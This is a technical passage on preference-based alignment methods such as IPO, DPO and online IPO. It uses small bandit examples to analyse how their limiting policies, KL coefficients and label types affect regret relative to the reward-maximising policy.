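As before, no policy can meet all three targets. This time most of the mismatch falls on $a$ and $b$, a pair that is rare in the data. IPO's limiting policy is (0.424, 0.353, 0.223), and its regret is 0.153. With unlimited data, IPO at $\beta=0.5$ therefore removes slightly less than half of the initial regret.

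Flet-Berliac and colleagues explain IPO's bias with a formula instead of this fit. They write that IPO maximises the probability of beating a response from the second distribution. The formula would be exact if both arms of a pair came from the same distribution, as Azar and colleagues and Chen and colleagues assume. In this bandit the arms come from different distributions, but the formula's policy differs from the least-squares limit by only about 0.001 in each probability. The formula gives gaps of 0.180, 0.459 and 0.639, and the regret is still 0.153.

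A measured regret can also include error from finite data and incomplete training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) separates this kind of error from error caused by the objective, but for a different quantity, the probability that two sampled answers are identical. The first term covers estimation, limited model capacity and optimisation, and can vanish with more data under suitable conditions, while the second can remain. The paper presents the split as an accounting identity because it does not estimate the two terms.

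In the bandit we can estimate the effects of sampling noise and limited training. About 150 of the 10,000 pairs compare $a$ with $b$, about 1,250 compare $a$ with $c$ and about 2,150 compare $b$ with $c$. Sampling noise in that many labels changes the final regret by about 0.004 (one standard error). Training is long enough to reach IPO's limit. If the policy's parameters are three logits, one for each arm, none has to move by more than 0.4, and 2,000 Adam updates at the paper's learning rate of 0.001 can move a logit by about 2. Nearly all of IPO's final regret must therefore come from its objective.

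DPO trained on the same sampled labels would have had some sampling error but no preference bias, so the experiment doesn't show that preference methods in general are biased.

### Giving IPO a smaller coefficient

The comparison used the same $\beta$ in the IPO loss as in $J$, the objective used to evaluate IPO. But the coefficient plays a different role in the IPO loss, where it sets the size of the target. From here on, $b$ denotes the coefficient in the IPO loss, and $\beta$ stays at 0.5 in $J$.

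Changing $b$ divides all of IPO's log-ratio gaps by the same number and leaves their proportions alone. On the bandit's data the gaps are

$$\frac{0.092}{b},\qquad \frac{0.229}{b},\qquad \frac{0.321}{b},$$

for $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$ and $a$ over $c$ (the arm $b$ is unrelated to the coefficient). The reward optimum needs gaps of 1, 2 and 3. At $b=0.107$ the gap between $a$ and $c$ is exactly 3, and the other two are 0.86 and 2.14. The regret is then about 0.001.

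| Policy | Training coefficient | Probabilities of $a$, $b$, $c$ | Average reward | KL from reference | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform start | none | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.833 | 0 | 0.292 |
| IPO | 0.5 | 0.424, 0.353, 0.223 | 1.989 | 0.033 | 0.153 |
| IPO | 0.107 | 0.679, 0.287, 0.034 | 2.306 | 0.363 | 0.001 |
| IPO, lowest regret | 0.101 | 0.693, 0.278, 0.029 | 2.318 | 0.386 | 0.0007 |
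| Reward optimum | 0.5 | 0.705, 0.259, 0.035 | 2.318 | 0.385 | 0 |

We can split the preference bias into scale error, which a different training coefficient would remove, and shape error, which remains at every coefficient. Measured in regret, IPO's shape error in this bandit is 0.0007, the minimum over all values of $b$. The other 0.152 is scale error, more than 99% of the total.

Most of the correction follows from the losses alone. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) writes both losses as the average of $f(\beta h_\pi)$ over winner–loser pairs, with $f(z)=(z-\frac12)^2$ for IPO and $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ for DPO. For small $z$, the DPO function expands to

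$$\log(1+e^{-z})\approx\log 2-\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{8}=\frac18(z-2)^2+\text{constant}.$$

DPO's target for $z$ is therefore about 2, compared with ½ for IPO. When reward differences are small, IPO with coefficient $\beta/4$ fits about the same policy as DPO with coefficient $\beta$. In the bandit, $\beta/4$ is 0.125, which gives IPO a regret of 0.005. The best coefficient is a little lower because the logistic curve flattens as reward differences grow.

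When they turn to language models, Flet-Berliac and colleagues acknowledge that $\beta$ is part of the problem definition in theory but a hyperparameter in practice, and they tuned it separately for each method. In their summarisation experiment, they chose 0.01 for IPO, a sixth of the value they chose for CoPG. They did not repeat the bandit experiment with a tuned $\beta$.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a small bandit to compare DPO with χPO, a variant that adds a chi-squared penalty. The example has two candidate reward functions and so few labels that the learner may select the wrong one. Even with the best $\beta$ for each method, DPO converges exponentially more slowly than χPO, so a wrong choice of coefficient can't explain the difference. The difference comes from limited data, though, which is a separate problem from preference bias.

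The nearly complete correction in the three-armed bandit depends on the rewards being close together. Multiplying the rewards and the $\beta$ in $J$ by four gives rewards of 10, 8 and 4 and $\beta=2$, and leaves the reward optimum unchanged because the ratios $R/\beta$ are the same. But the labels change, with $a$ now beating $c$ 99.8% of the time and $b$ beating $c$ 98.2% of the time. The logistic curve is almost flat there, so comparisons with $c$ barely separate $a$ from $b$ under IPO. IPO's gap between $b$ and $c$ is 6.2 times its gap between $a$ and $b$, while the ratio at the reward optimum is two. IPO's regret is 0.903 with the coefficient $b=2$, and the best coefficient, about 0.09, lowers it only to 0.064. This remaining regret is the shape error, and it is now 7% of the total, compared with less than half a percent before.

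The correction has also grown, from a factor of about five to more than twenty, so IPO's coefficient and the coefficient in $J$ are not related by a fixed factor. Dividing by four is a good first guess when reward differences are small, but when they are large a developer has to search for the right value.

### Two prompts that need different coefficients

Developers usually train a language model with one KL coefficient for all prompts. Suppose there are two prompts with two possible responses each. The rewards differ by 4 on the first prompt and by 0.5 on the second. The reference policy and the data both give the two responses to a prompt equal probability, and $J$ has $\beta=0.5$.

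The reward optimum shifts the log-odds by $4/0.5=8$ on the first prompt and by $0.5/0.5=1$ on the second, a ratio of 8 to 1. It gives the better response 99.97% of the time on the first prompt and 73% of the time on the second.

With two equally frequent responses, the difference between their preference scores is $p-\frac12$, where $p$ is the probability that the better one wins. IPO with sampled labels therefore shifts the log-odds by

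$$\frac{\sigma(4)-\frac12}{b}=\frac{0.482}{b}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\sigma(0.5)-\frac12}{b}=\frac{0.122}{b}.$$

The ratio is 3.9 to 1 for every $b$. To match the reward optimum, IPO would need $b=0.060$ on the first prompt and $b=0.122$ on the second.

With hard labels, both prompts get the same log-odds shift. Azar and colleagues find that when one of two responses always wins, the shift is $0.5/b$. That holds here whether the reward difference is 4 or 0.5, so the ratio of the two prompts' shifts is 1 to 1.

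For each kind of label, we can look for the single $b$ that gives the lowest total regret over the two prompts. For sampled labels it solves

$$0.482\,\sigma'(h_1)(h_1-8)+0.122\,\sigma'(h_2)(h_2-1)=0,$$

where $h_1=0.482/b$, $h_2=0.122/b$ and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. For hard labels $h_1=h_2=h$, and the same condition reduces to $h-8+h-1=0$, or $h=4.5$.

| Objective | Best single coefficient | Log-odds shift, first prompt | Log-odds shift, second prompt | Total regret |
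|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| IPO, sampled labels | 0.092 | 5.26 | 1.34 | 0.010 |
| IPO, hard labels | 0.111 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.146 |

For sampled labels, the total regret at the original coefficient of 0.5 is 0.843, so the scale error again accounts for about 99% of it. The remaining 0.010 is small even though the log-odds are 5.26 instead of 8, because either value makes the better response almost certain. IPO gives the worse response about once in 190 answers, and the reward optimum gives it once in 3,000. With rewards only 4 apart, this difference lowers the average reward only slightly. It would matter more if the rare bad answer were very harmful, but then its reward should be much lower too.

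With hard labels, tuning the KL coefficient for total regret makes the policy worse than the untrained reference policy on the second prompt, where the responses are nearly equal. The policy gives the better response 99% of the time instead of 73%, and its regret on that prompt is 0.132, compared with 0.060 for the reference policy.

The equal reference probabilities also keep the shape error low. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response to the first prompt only 0.1% of the time, with the data and everything else unchanged. The reward optimum multiplies the odds by $e^8$, or about 2,981, and gives that response 75% of the time. IPO with sampled labels and $b=0.092$ would give it only 16% of the time. The best single coefficient falls to 0.061, which raises the better response's probability to 72% on the first prompt but gives 88% on the second, where 73% is optimal. The lowest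 total regret rises to 0.034, more than three times its previous value. This case matters for language models because any one long response has a tiny probability under the reference policy.

A separate coefficient for each prompt would solve the two-prompt problem completely, because with two responses per prompt there is only one log-ratio gap to get right. With three or more responses to a prompt, some shape error would remain, as in the bandit. Some methods do adapt the coefficient. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes one, β-DPO, whose proponents argue that $\beta$ should follow the statistics of the implicit reward margin, the difference between the scores that the policy assigns to the two responses. They argue this because preference pairs vary in quality, not to correct IPO's bias. Removing that bias on purpose would require knowing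 how large the reward differences on each prompt are, and hard labels don't contain that information.

### Comparing reward at equal KL

The same $\beta$ can also have different effects in methods that all use a reward. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) discusses a single model that serves many users, each with their own weights on several rewards. The model uses the same $\beta$ as baselines that train a separate model for each reward, but the part of its behaviour that all users share responds to each reward only in proportion to that reward's average weight. If the average weight is a third, this part shifts as if $\beta$ were three times as large. This result is exact only for a policy that ignores the user's weights.

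It is fairer to train each method with many coefficients and plot the average reward of each resulting policy against its KL divergence from the reference. The reward optima form the upper edge of this plot, because any other policy with the same KL divergence as the reward optimum for a given coefficient has the same penalty but a lower $J$, and therefore a lower average reward. A policy with only a scale error lies elsewhere on this edge, while one with a shape error lies below it.

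The vertical distance to the edge is the policy's regret when we change the coefficient in $J$ until the reward optimum has the same KL divergence as the policy. IPO's limit in the original bandit, trained with $\beta=0.5$, has a KL divergence of 0.033 and an average reward of 1.9890. The reward optimum with the same divergence has a coefficient of about 2.3 and a reward of 1.9892. IPO has therefore found almost the best policy for a much larger KL coefficient. Someone who wants $\beta=0.5$ in $J$ still loses 0.153, but only because they assumed $\beta$ meant the same thing in both objectives.

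Several studies of direct alignment methods plot results this way. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* trains DPO and three variants with coefficients of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01 and compares the resulting frontiers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) plots a model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, against the KL divergence. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares a family of losses in a synthetic setting with a known "golden" reward and finds that their trade-off curves look similar. It also gives a reason to plot results against the measured divergence instead of the coefficient. When $\beta$ is small, the regularisation in an offline loss correlates only weakly with the actual KL divergence, because the loss constrains the policy on the responses in the data, while the divergence depends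 on the responses the policy itself produces.

Flet-Berliac and colleagues also plot reward against KL for language models, but they show each method with only one coefficient, using points from successive stages of a single training run. A policy halfway through a run with a small coefficient may differ from the policy that a larger coefficient would have produced at the same KL, so the plot mixes the objective's bias with the effect of the training path.

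The shape error would be visible on a plot of the two-prompt example, with rewards and divergences summed over the prompts. At its best coefficient, IPO with sampled labels gets 0.008 less total reward than the best policy with the same total divergence, and IPO with hard labels gets 0.036 less.

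## What happens when each pair is labelled only once, or always for the higher reward?

DPO finds the reward optimum by matching win frequencies, which works only if those frequencies reflect the size of the reward gap. When a pair is labelled only once, or always for the higher-reward response (hard labels), the observed win rate is 0 or 1. No finite reward difference produces those rates, so DPO has no finite solution for the pair. IPO does have one, but it depends only on which response won.

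### Why DPO's gap never stops growing

Suppose $y$ won a fraction $q$ of its comparisons with $y'$, and write $h$ for the log-ratio gap $h_\pi(y,y')$. DPO's loss on this pair is

$$-q\log\sigma(\beta h)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-\beta h),$$

which is smallest at $\beta h=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. If $q=1$, only $\log(1+e^{-\beta h})$ remains. This falls with every increase in $h$, so training keeps widening the gap for as long as it runs.

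The KL coefficient $\beta$ affects only how fast the gap grows. Late in training, the slope of the loss is about $\beta e^{-\beta h}$, so under plain gradient descent each doubling of the number of steps adds $(\log 2)/\beta$ to the gap, which is 1.4 at $\beta=0.5$ and 0.35 at $\beta=2$. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) also note in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that $\beta$ can slow the optimiser but cannot change where it ends up.

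Azar and colleagues consider two responses, one of which always wins, with a uniform reference policy and uniform data. DPO gives the winner probability 1 at every $\beta$. IPO again raises the winner's log-odds by $0.5/\beta$, so the winner's probability is $\sigma(0.5/\beta)$. The table also shows the reward optimum for a small and a large reward difference.

| $\beta$ | DPO | IPO | Reward optimum, difference 0.1 | Reward optimum, difference 4 |
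|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 1.000 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.550 | 0.9997 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.562 | 0.512 | 0.881 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.512 | 0.502 | 0.599 |

IPO responds to $\beta$, but its column is the same for both reward differences.

With more responses, hard labels on every pair make DPO put all the probability on the response with the highest reward, as reward maximisation without a KL penalty would. In general, DPO has a finite solution only if the compared responses cannot be divided into two groups, one of which won every comparison with the other. Hard labels always allow such a division when the rewards differ, because the best response can form a group of its own.

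### The three-response experiment

Azar and colleagues also trained DPO and IPO on a dataset with one label for each pair of three responses: $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$, and $a$ beats $c$. The policy had one parameter per response. They ran Adam for 18,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 and mini-batches of nine labels, using ten seeds for each of several values of $\beta$. In every run, the DPO policy became deterministic and chose $a$. The IPO policy kept some probability on all three responses when $\beta$ was large.

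IPO's limit on this dataset is the least-squares fit to a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for every label. The fitted gap is $1/(3\beta)$ between neighbours in the order and $2/(3\beta)$ between $a$ and $c$. At $\beta=0.5$, the probabilities, in the same order, are 0.563, 0.289 and 0.148.

Azar and colleagues use another dataset to argue, correctly, that DPO gives zero probability to any response that never wins. But the dataset in the published paper can't show this, because its only two labels are $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$. Since $c$ does not occur in it, the parameter for $c$ has no effect on either loss, and since the two labels cancel, both methods should return the reference policy. Adding one label for $a$ over $c$ would demonstrate the claim. DPO would then push the probability of $c$ to zero at every $\beta$, while IPO at $\beta=0.5$ would leave it at 16%.

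### One sampled label per pair

Sampling the labels doesn't help if each pair gets only one label. Azar and colleagues give the example of a response that truly wins 80% of the time. With a few labels, its observed win rate can easily be 1, and DPO then gives the other response zero probability at every $\beta$. Five labels for such a pair all agree about a third of the time. Pairs with large reward differences need far more labels to make disagreement likely. When the rewards differ by 4, even a hundred labels all agree 16% of the time.

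The bandit with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1 illustrates the problem. Suppose we sample one Bradley–Terry label for each of the three pairs and train DPO to convergence from a uniform reference policy. We calculated the figures for this bandit ourselves, both here and below.

| Sampled labels | Chance | DPO's limiting policy | Regret at $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ beats both others | 50.9% | always $a$ | 0.175 |
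| $b$ beats both others | 27.6% | always $b$ | 0.675 |
| $c$ beats both others | 4.9% | always $c$ | 1.675 |
| The three wins form a cycle | 16.6% | reference policy | 0.292 |

DPO's average regret is 0.41, so training on these labels is worse on average than leaving the policy unchanged, which gives a regret of 0.29. IPO with the same coefficient averages 0.19. It ranks the same wrong responses as best, but shifts the policy towards them less.

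In this bandit, sampling ten labels per pair prevents the divergence more than 99% of the time, so DPO has a finite solution. But language-model datasets rarely have that many labels per pair. Fisch and colleagues expect only one, or at most a few, in many practical situations.

### What IPO keeps under hard labels

Hard labels remove the risk of picking the wrong winner, but they keep only the rank of each response. If the data are uniform over three arms, the best arm ties with itself and always beats the other two, so its preference score is $(\frac12+1+1)/3=\frac56$. The middle arm scores ½ and the worst scores ⅙. These scores are the same for any three distinct rewards, so IPO's limit is the policy it reached on the ordered dataset above.

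| Limiting policy | Regret at $\beta=0.5$ | Regret at $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (uniform) | 0.292 | 0.092 |
| DPO, hard labels (always $a$) | 0.175 | 1.62 |
| IPO, hard labels | 0.059 | 0.029 |

DPO's error looks mild at $\beta=0.5$ because the reward optimum already gives $a$ a probability of 71%. At $\beta=2$ the reward optimum is nearly uniform, and the greedy policy has almost 18 times the regret of the reference policy. DPO on hard labels therefore does the most harm when a developer has chosen a large $\beta$ to be cautious.

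IPO does well in this bandit. At $\beta=0.5$, its regret is lower with hard labels than with unlimited sampled labels, which give a regret of 0.150 on the same uniform pairs. Hard labels produce larger gaps, which happens to correct some of IPO's scale error. Tuning IPO's own coefficient to about 0.26 reduces the hard-label regret to 0.006. With sampled labels, tuning removes nearly all the regret.

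Equally spaced ranks suit these rewards because the rewards are spread fairly evenly. If the rewards were instead 2.5, 2.49 and −10, the reward optimum at $\beta=0.5$ would split almost evenly between the two good arms and never pick the bad one. IPO on hard labels must make the gap between the two good arms as large as the gap between the second and the bad one. Its best coefficient gives the first arm 93% and the second 6%, with a regret of 0.26. Since no other coefficient does better, all of this regret is shape error.

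Near-ties also matter for a criticism by Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) in *Explicit Preference Optimization*. They consider a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. Under mild assumptions about the labelled responses, they prove that if such a loss improves the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor, it must also move the policy away from the optimum on prompts where the reference policy was already optimal. The DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through $h$, which is zero at the reference policy, and for almost any set of recorded labels the loss falls when $h$ moves away from zero.

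How much this criticism of DPO matters depends on what "optimal" means. Under $J$, the reference policy is optimal for a prompt only if all its responses have equal rewards. With unlimited sampled labels, each of two such responses wins half the time, and both DPO and IPO leave the policy unchanged. With a single label, both change it. At $\beta=0.5$ and with a uniform reference policy, IPO shifts two tied responses to 73% and 27%, a regret of 0.055, and DPO gives one of them all the probability, a regret of 0.347. Under $J$, then, the criticism applies mostly when labels are scarce.

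### What protects a language model, and how far

Developers have trained many useful models with DPO on one label per pair, and Flet-Berliac and colleagues used hard labels in their own language-model tests, so something must usually stop the gaps from growing without limit.

Part of the explanation is that a language model has no separate parameter for each response, so a thousand pairs with a similar contrast, labelled once each, act somewhat like one pair with a thousand labels. If the labels are sampled, some favour each side of the contrast, so the fitted gap stays finite.

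Hard labels can disagree in this way too, but only because other features also influence the winner. Suppose the more polite answer has the higher reward in 70% of pairs and the model can detect only politeness. DPO then fits an implicit reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85. This measures how often the more polite answer has the higher reward, not how much reward politeness adds. It stays finite only while the model can't tell the 70% from the 30%. A model with enough capacity can fit every label, and the reward differences then grow again.

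Underfitting is another safeguard in two-stage RLHF. Azar and colleagues observe that when the recorded win rates are all 0 or 1, the best-fitting rewards are infinite, but in practice the reward model is underfitted and its rewards stay finite. They consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the final policy close to the reference. DPO loses this safeguard because it skips the reward model.

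A small calculation shows the effect. Let $d$ be the reward difference that a reward model fits to a pair with one label, and add a penalty on large differences, so that training minimises

$$\log(1+e^{-d})+\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$ the minimum is at $d\approx3.4$. Maximising this reward under the KL penalty shifts the log-odds by $3.4/\beta$, which is 6.7 at $\beta=0.5$ and 1.7 at $\beta=2$, so the KL coefficient affects the policy again. The $\lambda$ penalty keeps the gap finite, but every isolated pair with a single label gets the same 3.4, whether its true reward difference is 0.1 or 10. Someone who labelled the pairs with their own reward model already knows the true difference, and can train on the win probabilities computed from it instead of the winners.

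Early stopping has a similar limitation. If training ends after a fixed number of steps, DPO's gap on isolated pairs is finite and depends on $\beta$, which may be why $\beta$ seems to regularise DPO in practice. But the gap also depends on the length of training, and it doesn't depend on the reward difference.

Fisch and colleagues show that, even with early stopping, the same stopping point can be too late for some pairs and too early for others. They analyse a bag-of-words model, which multiplies the probabilities of a response's words regardless of order. When the winner and loser are nearly the same, DPO moves probability from the winner towards responses that only repeat the distinguishing word. The model deteriorates fastest on these similar pairs, so a developer has to choose between harming performance on them and undertraining on more distinct pairs.

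A model starts with a vocabulary of five equally likely words and is trained on a single label, in which "the film was good" is preferred to "the film was bad". Training raises the score of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount. The probability of the preferred sentence starts at 0.16% and rises slightly before falling. Once each score has moved by 2, it is 0.06%, while the probability of "good good good good" has reached 24%. The loss has fallen throughout, because "the film was good" has become 55 times as likely as "the film was bad".

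This result depends on a very crude model, but Fisch and colleagues have a more general result for the case where each response has its own parameter and occurs in only one pair. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probability of every loser goes to zero and every winner keeps some probability, however small. The loss doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes, so a policy can approach the minimum while giving almost all its probability to responses that nobody compared. The greedy policy in the three-arm example is a comparatively good outcome, which is possible because the comparisons link all the arms.

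*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves the related result that a DPO policy can satisfy the paper's assumption about reward accuracy and still have an arbitrarily large divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$. This divergence grows when the policy gives very low probability to responses that are common under the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether DPO training could produce such a policy, so the proof does not show that the failure is common.

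### When the model has too little capacity

Restricting the model so that it cannot fit every label creates other problems. In the bandit that *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* uses to compare DPO with χPO, DPO wrongly extrapolates rewards to responses outside the dataset and, as a result, lowers the probability of preferred responses inside it. Both candidate rewards are finite, so $\beta$ does have an effect, but DPO needs a large $\beta$ to avoid overfitting, which increases its bias.

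More labels don't necessarily help either. In the one-parameter example by Gopalan and colleagues, even unlimited sampled labels can push the policy away from the best response. We can calculate how lopsided the data must be. DPO moves in the wrong direction when

$$0.231\,n_{13}>0.462\,n_{12}+0.381\,n_{23},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between responses $i$ and $j$, and responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 2, 3 and 1. If the other two pairs are equally common, the pair with rewards 2 and 1 has to make up more than 65% of the data. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO moves the right way.

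Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss so that the fit is no longer limited to rewards that the policy can express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and tested how often it scored the better response above the worse one on RewardBench 2. AuxDPO raised accuracy by 32% relative to the starting model, and DPO raised it by 14%. This fits their explanation, but the added variables could also have helped by reducing overfitting to individual labels. The test also measures ranking rather than $J$.

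*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou et al., 2025) compares DPO with two-stage RLHF under unlimited data for each combination of strong and weak reward and policy models. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent $\pi^*$, RLHF is never worse than DPO and is sometimes better. If only the reward model is too weak, DPO has the advantage. If both are too weak, the methods tie when the two models can express exactly the same rewards, and otherwise either can do better. When the labels come from a reward model that is itself the target, the reward is known exactly, so the cases with a weak reward model can't occur and DPO can at best equal reward maximisation.

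With finite data, the methods can perform differently even when both models are strong enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token responses, where the reward for the first token depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model needs to identify only those $k$ features. DPO has to learn the right probability for the first token, which also depends on how good the possible second tokens are and so can depend on all $d$ features. With $n$ labels, a practical reward estimator has an error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$.

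DPO's bound shrinks faster as $n$ grows, so these two bounds show a difference between the methods only while $n$ is below roughly $d^2/(k\log d)$. With 1,000 features of which 5 matter, that is about 29,000 labels if we ignore constants. An estimator that searches directly for the $k$ relevant features has a smaller error, of order $k\log d/n$, and keeps its advantage at any $n$, but it requires much more computation.

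Shi and colleagues also tested this with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs from a safety dataset. They trained one copy with DPO and another as an ordinary reward model, and compared the rewards they learned. As the number of pairs fell, the ordinary reward model did better than DPO's implicit one, both on labels of which answer was better and on labels of which was safer. The experiment used only three seeds and a small, old model, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect the theory predicts than for its size.

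## Does it matter which responses are compared, and does fresh sampling remove the bias?

With labels sampled from the Bradley–Terry model, DPO converges to the same policy however the compared responses are chosen, provided that every response can appear. IPO's policy does depend on that choice, because a response's preference score, unlike its reward, depends on the responses it is compared with. Drawing fresh pairs from the policy during training changes those responses, but IPO still does not reach the reward optimum. We calculated the figures for the small bandits below ourselves.

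### How the opponents change the score

In the bandit with rewards 2.5, 2 and 1, the top gap (between the best and middle arms) is half the bottom gap (between the middle and worst arms). The table shows the ratio of the top gap to the bottom gap in preference scores for three data distributions, both with these rewards and with all of them multiplied by four.

| Data distribution $\mu$ | Top gap ÷ bottom gap, rewards 2.5, 2, 1 | Top gap ÷ bottom gap, rewards 10, 8, 4 |
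|---|---|---|
| 90% worst arm, 5% each of the others | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 90% best arm, 5% each of the others | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| In reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When most opponents are the worst arm, the other two arms both win easily, and their win rates are close together because the logistic curve flattens at high win probabilities. When most opponents are the best arm, the two weaker arms both usually lose, and their win rates are close together instead.

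With the smaller rewards, the choice of data hardly affects the policy. At $\beta=0.5$, IPO gives the best arm 42% probability when the worst arm dominates the data and 43% when the best arm does. With the larger rewards, which of the two gaps IPO treats as larger depends on the choice of data.

Chen and colleagues prove a general result about such shifts for strongly transitive preferences, which include Bradley–Terry ones. For any two responses, the better one's advantage against an opponent is how much more often it beats that opponent than the worse one does. Suppose this advantage is concentrated among strong opponents, meaning that its average over the best $m$ opponents is never below its average over all of them. Moving $\mu$ towards better responses then widens the gap that IPO learns between the two responses. In the bandit, the top pair meets this condition, and its score gap grows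 from 0.090 to 0.121 as the data move from mostly worst to mostly best. The bottom pair fails it, and its gap shrinks from 0.229 to 0.199.

They argue that language models often satisfy the condition, because a prompt has a few good responses and a long tail of bad ones. Under Bradley–Terry preferences, it holds for every pair of good responses if their rewards are far enough above the tail's and not too close together. If five of 1,000 possible responses are good and the rest score at least 5 points lower, the good ones need to differ by only about 0.09. Sampling from a better model then makes IPO separate the good responses more sharply, which makes its output less diverse.

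Sampling can do more damage when the win probabilities don't come from a reward. In the earlier example, $a$ beats $b$ and $c$ 51% of the time and $b$ beats $c$ 99% of the time, so IPO prefers $b$ when all three are sampled equally. It prefers $a$ only if $c$ makes up less than about 2% of the data. Chen and colleagues show that whenever one response beats every other, some $\mu$ makes IPO rank it first, but no single $\mu$ works for all preferences. For some transitive preferences, no $\mu$ that covers every response recovers the whole order.

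### When the policy supplies its own opponents

A developer with a reward model can label new responses at any time, so the training data doesn't have to stay fixed. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced online IPO, which keeps the IPO loss but samples both responses in each pair from the current policy. Online IPO holds these samples fixed when computing the gradient, so the gradient omits the policy's effect on which pairs are sampled.

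The fixed-$\mu$ solution tells us where this can stop. Training is stationary only if the policy is already the IPO optimum for the data it generates:

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{p(y\succ\pi)/\beta}.$$

The policy appears on both sides, so this condition has to be solved for the policy. A solution is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy. Each player receives the probability that its response beats the other's, minus $\beta$ times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus $\beta$ times the other player's. Against a fixed opponent, the best policy is the IPO optimum for that opponent. A policy that satisfies the condition is therefore the best reply to itself, so when both players use it, neither gains by changing policy alone. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that the average online IPO update points in the same direction as the self-play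 update, which improves a policy's payoff against a copy of itself.

An example with two possible responses is enough to show that the equilibrium is not the reward optimum. Their preference scores differ by the same amount whatever mix of the two they are compared against, so online IPO has the same limit and the same bias as offline IPO.

We can solve the condition for the three arms by iteration. With $\beta=0.5$, we start from the uniform reference policy, compute each arm's score against the current policy, insert the scores into the formula to get a new policy, and repeat.

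| Round | Probabilities of the arms, best to worst | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.292 |
| 1 | 0.431, 0.346, 0.223 | 0.150 |
| 2 | 0.432, 0.344, 0.224 | 0.150 |
| Limit | 0.432, 0.344, 0.224 | 0.150 |

The first round is ordinary IPO on uniform pairs, and fresh sampling barely improves on it. Most of the remaining regret again comes from scale error. Lowering the coefficient in the online IPO loss to about 0.115 reduces the regret to less than 0.001.

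Tuning the coefficient works less well with the larger rewards of 10, 8 and 4 and $\beta=2$ in $J$. At its best coefficient, online IPO has a regret of 0.067, compared with 0.008 for offline IPO on uniform pairs. A good policy mostly produces the best arm, and the two weaker arms both lose to it nearly every time, so online IPO makes the gap between them too small. On this problem, fresh sampling increases the shape error.

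IPO-MD, which Calandriello and colleagues propose in the same paper, combines the two kinds of opponent by drawing responses from a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference. In the original bandit, both extremes of the mixture have a regret of 0.150, so there is little to gain from combining them.

Several later algorithms aim to reach the equilibrium faster or more reliably. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, note that some self-play methods guarantee convergence only for the average of all the policies produced during training. Using that average is impractical for language models because a developer would have to store and run every past version. Their method takes a trial step using scores against the current policy, then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using scores against the trial policy. With exact scores,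 the final policy approaches the equilibrium at an exponential rate. With noisy scores, an error remains that grows with the noise. A better solver still has the same target, so in the three-armed bandit it would just reach the policy with a regret of 0.150 sooner.

### Fresh sampling and DPO

For DPO, fresh sampling affects the speed of learning but need not affect the result. Calandriello and colleagues show that if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the reward optimum $\pi^*$ is a stationary point of both online and offline DPO, because it minimises the DPO loss on every pair, whichever pairs the policy generates.

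In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse how quickly online DPO converges to $\pi^*$. They assume exact Bradley–Terry probabilities and a class of policies, linear in known features, that contains $\pi^*$. In each round, the current policy generates a batch of pairs, and the next policy minimises the DPO loss on that batch. A better policy produces more of the responses that matter for estimating $\pi^*$, so the next batch is more informative. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

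An offline learner, which can compare only responses from the initial policy, does much worse than online DPO on the hardest problems. Let $C$ measure how poorly the initial policy covers the directions needed to estimate $\pi^*$. Online DPO reaches an error $\varepsilon$ in the policy's parameters with about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ labels, while the offline learner needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$. An online method can therefore outperform an offline one even when both have the same optimum.

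Fresh responses don't make up for hard labels, however, which leave DPO without a finite solution on new pairs as well as old ones.

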